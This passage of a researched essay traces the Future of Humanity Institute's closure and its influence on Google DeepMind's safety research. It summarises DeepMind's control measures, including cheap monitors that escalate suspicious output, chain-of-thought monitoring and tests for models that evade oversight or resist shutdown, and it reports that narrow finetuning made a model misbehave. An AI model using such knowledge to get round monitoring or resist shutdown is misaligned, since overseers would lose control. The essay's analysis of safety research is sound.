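Most people who worked at FHI would have had to leave anyway. Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so the institute gave two- or three-year contracts and extended only those of people it particularly wanted to keep. Sandberg roughly estimates that it offered extensions to 30% of the people it hired. If all 40 people at FHI's peak had been on first contracts of three years, about 13 contracts would have ended each year, and about nine of those people would have left. Junior researchers who could take a permanent job at DeepMind often did not have the option of staying at FHI.

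Access to large models became more important over time. When Leike left in 2016, FHI could still run experiments comparable with DeepMind's, and it did so the next year on Atari games. By 2023 the gap between FHI and the industry labs was wide. The experiment with GPT-2 and GPT-4 required retraining GPT-4, which OpenAI did not let outsiders do freely at the time. The MONA team also had to train one of Google's Gemini models.

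Even so, a good deal of safety research remains possible outside the companies. Evans's group found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They retrained the model through a service that OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI still decided what they could change and see, and it could have withdrawn the service.

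### The hiring freeze

Limits on hiring, rather than a lack of money, stopped FHI from growing. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave it £13.3 million. The donation behind this grant was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. Much of the money went unspent because the faculty had few administrators to handle recruitment and then, in 2020, stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds.

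Sandberg describes the institute's last years as a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. Staff invented a unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which is what it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after the donor and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who ran a project there to forecast the spread of Covid-19, found a donor willing to pay for forecasts covering the whole world. Part of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, which made it too difficult for the university to accept, and the expansion never happened.

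GovAI left in 2021 to escape these restrictions, taking FHI's largest team with it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built up a programme for young researchers, resigned that August. According to Ough, the institute was back to its 2017 size by mid-2022. The faculty sometimes negotiated exceptions to the freeze, but not enough to replace the people who left.

The hiring freeze cannot have driven out Leike and Kenton, who left years before it, or Farquhar, who had already gone to OATML. It may well have influenced Dafoe's move to industry. Its main effect, though, was to keep FHI from filling the posts that people left. FHI was designed to lose most of its researchers every few years, so it could survive only if it could hire new ones.

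### The university's side

Oxford has said very little in public about the closure. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the statement it had already given. It said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Chris Timpson, who chaired the faculty from 2018, declined to comment.

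Much of the criticism of FHI therefore comes from former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that during his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough collected some of the faculty's complaints, which were mostly small. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill.

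The friction also had larger causes. FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, FHI's former assistant director, said that philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the university took this badly.

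Sandberg admits that the institute invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in Oxford would take its messages. In his resignation letter to Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

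The Global Priorities Institute, which also used philanthropic money to study large questions, survived in the same faculty. Its survival suggests that the faculty's rules alone did not make such a centre impossible, though Ough calls it less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Every former member of FHI whom Ough interviewed believed that the restrictions were meant to throttle it. The freeze and the unspent money are well established, but the faculty's motives remain a matter of opinion because it has not commented.

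### The closure

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He apologized because a critic was about to release the email. The university suspended him during an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues, which left FHI without its director for months. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

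Senior staff had meanwhile been looking for a solution. They considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, leaving the university as GovAI had done, and hiring a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom directed the research. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff wanted to keep their connection with Oxford.

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 Hammond learned that FHI was closing from a university technician who had come to take back his computer. The institute shut on 16 April. According to Bostrom, whose account Oxford has not contradicted, the university cited a lack of administrative capacity and told him that the email had played no part.

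### Did the moves spread safety research or drain it?

In its closing statement, FHI took a positive view of where its people and subjects had gone, writing that topics which had once struggled "at the margins of a single philosophy department" were now pursued by leading AI companies, government agencies and non-profits. Sandberg likewise counts the organisations that grew out of FHI as a success, although he adds that many of them are unlike it or have other goals. On this view, the institute was supposed to start new fields and then hand them over.

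In 2019 Leike made the more practical argument that safety researchers should work inside the projects that build advanced AI. Dafoe's career partly supports this argument. Dafoe, who could recommend at FHI that companies test their models for dangerous abilities, now directs people who do this testing at Google DeepMind.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who became a prominent critic of the industry, took the opposite view of such arrangements in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that a few companies control the computing power and data that modern AI requires, which lets them influence what academics study and which critics can make a living. She was writing about AI research in general, but her argument applies especially to safety, because outsiders must rely more on a company's own account of its precautions if the people best able to judge them work for the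 company.

Miles Brundage, who led a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of an FHI workshop, came to a related conclusion after six years at OpenAI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he explained that he wanted to publish more freely and that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working for it. He did not regard his time there as wasted, but he thought an insider could not also do the job of an independent researcher.

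Leike's resignation bears on both arguments. He had a senior post, a famous co-leader and a public promise of computing power, but by his own account he still could not get what his team needed. This is a serious problem for the view that having a researcher inside a company is enough. Yet he then joined another AI company, so he evidently still thought the work belonged in one.

Companies hired some of FHI's people, but the faculty prevented it from replacing them, so the claim that industry drained independent research fits FHI rather badly. GovAI lost its founder to DeepMind in the year it became independent, but it could recruit freely and has flourished. It listed 60 people on its team in 2026, one and a half times as many as FHI had at its height.

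GovAI's independence in Whittaker's sense is harder to judge. Four of its 26 outside affiliates and adjunct fellows, including Dafoe, work at Google DeepMind, and none is listed at OpenAI or Anthropic. Such ties give the centre access to people who know how a company makes decisions, but it might also hesitate to criticise friends who work there. Leung, by contrast, learned how OpenAI works from the inside and now helps run the government body that tests such companies' models.

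## How much of Google DeepMind's safety research traces back to FHI

Three of DeepMind's published plans for safety research cover most of the period since 2016: a 2018 statement of the safety team's programme, a long technical paper from April 2025, and the company's rules for its most powerful models, which Google last revised in April 2026. If FHI shaped this work, its concepts, papers or people should appear in these documents.

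### The 2018 programme

DeepMind's safety team started a blog in September 2018. Victoria Krakovna announced it on LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), and wrote that the first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, sorted the problems of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means getting a system to pursue what its designers really want. Robustness means keeping it working safely when conditions change or somebody attacks it, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it while it runs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the same three categories to explain AI safety.

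Two of the headings, specification and robustness, had appeared ten months earlier in DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classed a problem as one of specification if the agent's reward differed from what the designers wanted, and as one of robustness if the two agreed. Safe interruptibility, the subject of Orseau and Armstrong's joint paper, came first in its list of eight problems, so the work behind the 2018 programme traces back partly to FHI.

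Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published a rival agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in June 2016, the same month as Orseau and Armstrong's paper. It set out five practical research problems, four of which are also on DeepMind's list of eight: side effects, gaming the reward, safe exploration, and distributional shift, in which a system meets situations unlike those it was trained on. The fifth was how to supervise a system when it is impractical to check its work properly very often, and Leike's reward-modelling agenda dealt with much the same question in 2018. Self-modification, another problem on DeepMind's list, had interested Orseau since his work with Ring in 2011.

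The work on robustness owed even less to FHI. DeepMind's *Robust and verified AI* describes how to make a neural network obey a mathematical rule, such as keeping an output between two limits. Testers can search for an input that breaks the rule, but they may miss one, and the network then looks more reliable than it is. Several research groups, including one at DeepMind, therefore developed training methods that do not depend on any particular way of searching. DeepMind cites machine learning research for this, none of it from FHI.

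### The technical paper of April 2025

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind intends to keep AI from seriously harming humanity. They plan for systems that do at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they prefer safeguards that engineers can quickly add to current training methods.

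The paper concentrates on misuse, in which a person tells a system to do harm, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. It leaves aside honest mistakes and harms that arise when many people, companies and AI systems interact without any one of them being at fault. The company counters misuse by testing models for dangerous abilities, restricting access to those abilities and protecting the models from theft.

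Its first defence against misalignment is to train the model well, which is difficult once people can no longer judge the model's answers. Shah and colleagues suggest having two copies of a model criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle flaw in its answer, the other has a reason to point it out. The researchers would also look for situations where the model behaves badly and train it on those.

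The second defence is meant for cases where this training has failed. Engineers would treat the model like an employee who might be disloyal, limiting what it can access and recording what it does. A monitoring system that uses little compute would read all the model's output and pass suspicious cases to a more capable system that uses more. To show that these measures are enough, the developer would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe.

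FHI appears in the paper mostly where Shah and colleagues explain why these precautions matter. They cite Toby Ord's *The Precipice* for existential risk, their clearest example of severe harm. They also warn that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless competitor races ahead, citing the model of such races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and another paper on the subject co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator. The references also include *Superintelligence*, Drexler's 2019 report on AI services and the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

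FHI's technical work with DeepMind is much harder to find in the 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues. They do not cite the 2020 paper on manipulating reward learning or any of the incentives papers that Carey or Everitt led. One safety case the 2025 paper proposes would argue that training gave a model no incentive to pursue harmful intermediate goals. Carey and Everitt developed their diagrams to answer this kind of question, and Everitt is an author of the 2025 paper, but the paper cites a 2024 post on Anthropic's research blog for the argument.

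Shah and colleagues' paper draws indirectly on some of the joint work by citing MONA, a training method for which Farquhar and his co-authors used incentive diagrams in a proof. It sets aside agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, which includes much of Orseau and Armstrong's work. Shah and colleagues regard such areas as "not yet mature enough" for their main programme, but worth investing in over a longer period.

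Owain Evans, who never joined DeepMind, had more technical influence. The paper cites at least nine works that he co-wrote. One, from his time at FHI, is a 2016 study of how to infer the preferences of people who are ignorant or inconsistent, written with Andreas Stuhlmüller and with Noah Goodman, who later co-wrote the DeepMind paper. Seven of the nine are studies of language models from 2022 or later, on topics such as what models know about their own situation and how training on a narrow task can make them misbehave more widely.

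By the same measure, Paul Christiano matters more than anyone at FHI. The references include at least 14 works that he wrote or co-wrote, among them the 2017 experiments with human preferences and the proposal to have AI systems debate each other. Christiano was once an FHI research associate, but he did most of this work at Berkeley, at OpenAI or independently. Citation counts are only a rough guide, since a single theorem could matter more than a dozen blog posts.

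At least four of the paper's 30 authors had held a post or internship at FHI: Dafoe, Farquhar, Kenton and Nanda. A fifth author, Vladimir Mikulik, appears in Sandberg's photograph of the 2018 safety discussion in FHI's Petrov Room, which shows only that he was there that day. The paper also has a link to Berkeley through its last author, Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the original paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The FHI and DeepMind seminar discussed that paper in 2016.

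### The Frontier Safety Framework

The Frontier Safety Framework sets out when Google must take extra precautions with a model. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the first version on 17 May 2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists later versions from February 2025, September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The April 2026 version, 3.1, was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

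Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability thresholds. A critical level is the smallest set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Version 3.1 added lower levels, called tracked levels, which mostly concern significant but less than severe harm. The framework bases its security recommendations on a scale from RAND, a policy research organisation, on which higher numbers mean stronger protection against theft of the model.

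| Threshold | Type | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Critical | Help people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| The same weapons | Tracked | Help the same people mount attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm | No fixed level |
| Cyber attacks | Critical | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | Level 2+ |
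| Harmful manipulation | Critical, exploratory | Systematically change what people believe and do when the stakes are high | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understand its own situation and evade basic oversight, so that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | No fixed level |
| Acceleration of AI research | Critical | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
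| Automation of AI research | Critical | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Level 4 |

Google tests each new frontier model against these thresholds before releasing it outside the company. The testers give it extra tools and computing time, since a criminal might do the same. An alert goes off somewhat below each critical level, to leave time to prepare before the next full assessment. If a model reaches a critical level, Google requires a safety case before releasing it. Google also requires one for risky internal uses if the model can greatly speed up AI research. But crossing a threshold does not by itself stop Google from developing the model further.

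The framework's closest link to FHI is *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, the 2023 paper that Shevlane led with several other former FHI researchers. Google's critical levels use nearly the same pessimistic rule as the paper, which is to judge a model by the harm its abilities would allow. Dafoe co-wrote the paper and was one of the three people who announced the framework.

However, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that in 2023 it introduced the idea of a company committing itself to such rules, and that the first policy followed that September. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Footnotes in Google's sections on risks and safeguards cite METR, the British government, RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and the April 2025 paper, but not FHI.

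There is also some continuity with the off-switch problem. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of the framework. *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation and shutdown* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported that this version extended Google's safety reviews to models that may resist shutdown. Google tests whether a model could escape oversight and adds safeguards if it might, but these tests don't use the mathematics of Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper.

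The framework is also exposed to the competitive pressure that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled. When Google decides whether to release a model, it may consider whether a competitor has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer did the same, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges that many of its precautions will do little good unless the rest of the industry adopts them.

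By October 2026 the company was applying the framework at length. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control. It finds that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. Little of this resembles the joint papers from around 2016.

Some of the people who do such assessments may no longer work at Google DeepMind. In *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, Darth Sahara (2026) reported on the Russian technology site iXBT that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move to Google's public policy division from September 2026. If they did, part of the work closest to Dafoe's old programme at FHI is no longer done at Google DeepMind, which hired him.

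### How FHI's influence could have travelled

FHI's influence is best documented through people. Former FHI researchers helped write the 2025 paper, the paper on extreme risks and the announcement of the framework. But they did not learn everything they know at FHI, and Nanda and Farquhar both learned their specialities elsewhere. The case for FHI's influence is strongest for Dafoe, whose work at DeepMind is closely related to his work at FHI.

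Joint papers are easy to trace but had less lasting effect. Orseau and Armstrong's paper led directly to one of DeepMind's experiments in 2017, and the work on incentives contributed a proof to MONA. Little else of the joint theory appears in the company's recent plans. The theorems mostly concern agents that learn in small, fully specified worlds, whereas Google DeepMind now has to supervise language models that write software.

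These documents share many concepts with FHI's work, but it is difficult to say where the concepts came from. For example, Shah and colleagues suggest testing whether a model is misaligned by giving it opportunities to pursue the intermediate goals described in the instrumental convergence thesis. They cite a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who did not work at FHI, rather than Bostrom or Armstrong. *Superintelligence* made these arguments famous, and a researcher who learned them from the book might see no need to cite it in a technical paper. Citations therefore probably understate FHI's intellectual influence, but nobody can tell by how much.

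FHI's effect on the field's credibility is even harder to trace. Sandberg believes that FHI's papers at AI conferences, written partly to answer sceptical practitioners, helped make the field respectable. They may well have made a difference in 2016, when DeepMind was building up its safety team and a paper with proofs could show that the subject was suitable for computer scientists. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out that year with authors from well-known laboratories and problems closer to engineers' daily work, probably did more to convince doubters inside the industry.

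On this evidence, FHI gave DeepMind several influential researchers and part of its early case for worrying about advanced AI, but few of the methods Google DeepMind now plans to use.

### Other explanations, and how to test them

DeepMind might have developed much the same programme without FHI. Legg was worried about AI before he co-founded the company, so it would probably have set up a safety team anyway. But that team might have worked on different problems or taken longer to find suitable researchers.

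The researchers around Marcus Hutter could have supplied DeepMind with both people and problems, but they were not completely separate from FHI. At the start of *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) cite Bostrom's 2014 book for the claim that AI raises serious safety concerns. Shah and colleagues list this survey among earlier reviews of the field. An idea could therefore have passed from FHI to DeepMind through Hutter's group in Canberra, and a reader who looked only for FHI's name in DeepMind's papers would miss it.

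DeepMind's safety methods seem to come more from Berkeley and OpenAI than from FHI. Many more of the techniques in the 2025 paper resemble their work than resemble anything FHI published. Christiano and his co-authors developed learning from human comparisons and debate between AI systems, while Dragan and her colleagues at Berkeley worked on robots that learn what people want. DeepMind's own researchers took part in some of this work, so the methods did not come entirely from outside.

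Language models also gave safety teams systems that could talk, write programs and pursue tasks on their own, and whose behaviour anyone with access could test. Shah and colleagues prioritise methods that already have empirical support and that engineers can use in current training. A team with those priorities would have less use for theorems about ideal agents, whether or not they came from FHI. FHI's technical influence may therefore have been larger in 2017 than the 2025 paper suggests.

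These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations that researchers could check:

- If the founders' concern was decisive, DeepMind's internal plans from before 2016 should already contain the main topics of the 2018 programme.
- If the seminars with FHI mattered, notes and drafts from 2016 and 2017 should show researchers starting or changing projects after them.
- If Hutter's circle was the main source, the early topics should follow his former students and collaborators from one employer to another, including to places with no link to Oxford.
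- If language models explain the decline of the theory, citations of such work should have fallen at about the same time in several laboratories, including those that never worked with FHI.

Published papers are enough for only the last two checks. The others would require DeepMind to release its early plans and notes. Interviews could help, but former colleagues may remember the ideas that later became important and forget the rest.

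Comparing DeepMind with other companies has so far produced little evidence of FHI's influence. Shah and colleagues write that their discussion is most similar to one Anthropic published in 2023, although theirs puts more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. If a competitor developed a similar programme without FHI's seminars and joint papers, these were probably not essential. The comparison is imperfect because people at both companies had read many of the same books, and researchers such as Nanda worked at both.

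### Who paid for the joint work

Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg's 2020 paper on reward learning lists DeepMind among its supporters, and one of the early papers on incentives credits the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. These acknowledgements do not show how much money was given or what it paid for. Three of the 2020 paper's four authors worked at DeepMind, so the company was contributing their time whether or not it also gave money.

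FHI did not depend on DeepMind for its income, and Sandberg does not name DeepMind among the institute's major funders. By his account, 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from Oxford's Martin School, 20% from private donors and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company. The European Research Council later awarded FHI €2 million, and Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and the far larger grant of 2018.

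FHI's work with Amlin was a much more conventional industry partnership. Amlin gave £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 and asked FHI to study whether insurers that relied on the same few catastrophe models might fail together. The two developed a way to score that risk, and FHI then passed the research on because it didn't fit the institute's interests well. DeepMind brought researchers who were already interested in FHI's subject. This made it less likely that funding would determine the topic, but the joint papers were still not an outside check on DeepMind, because its own employees helped write them.

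Careers were a subtler source of dependence, because a junior researcher on a short contract at FHI might have hoped to work at DeepMind and been reluctant to criticise it. There is no evidence that this changed any particular paper, and the 2020 paper's conclusion was awkward for every developer who wants to correct an AI system during training.

DeepMind had little commercial reason to restrict publication of the joint papers, which used proofs, diagrams, small grid worlds and simulated users. Other researchers could check this work without access to the company's systems. For the same reason, the papers gave FHI no special insight into how DeepMind's most capable systems behaved. There seems to be no public agreement setting out what FHI could see or whether DeepMind could review drafts before publication.

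### The agreement with the UK AI Security Institute

The nearest present equivalent is Google DeepMind's partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI announced a research agreement with the company in December 2025. According to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the agreement followed two years of collaboration, including joint work on testing models, and formed part of a wider partnership between the company and the British government's technology department. The research agreement provides for shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and dedicated work between the two teams.

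The first topics are chain-of-thought monitoring and the effects of AI on the economy. A chain of thought is the text in which a language model reasons towards an answer. A monitor that reads it may find a harmful plan before the model carries it out, if the text reflects what actually leads to the answer. Google lists this kind of monitoring as a possible safeguard for models that reach the framework's threshold for stealth, so the research could directly affect the company's rules. The economic work is meant to improve understanding of how AI will change the labour market over the long term.

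FHI could have offered ideas on both subjects in 2016. Its researchers had studied how agents might deceive their overseers, and an Oxford programme that began in collaboration with FHI had produced a famous estimate of how many jobs computers could take over. But FHI, part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, had no official role in testing DeepMind's models, and the joint papers did not require access to them. AISI has a testing programme and the backing of a government that can legislate. It also employs Jade Leung, one of GovAI's founders.

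AISI's position also has limits. The announcement includes a promise of joint publications but no rule for results that would embarrass the company or reveal a security weakness. The framework lets Google decide whether to involve outsiders in its assessments. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to inform the relevant authorities but does not promise to. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the latest version, welcomed the stronger security but criticised the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

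Outside testing has nevertheless become a regular part of Google's assessments. The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on independent tests for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation. The outside testers can examine a model that millions of people may use, which FHI's researchers could not do through their joint papers with DeepMind. But FHI could study a problem years before it appeared in any product, and publish an answer without needing a company's permission to run the experiment.
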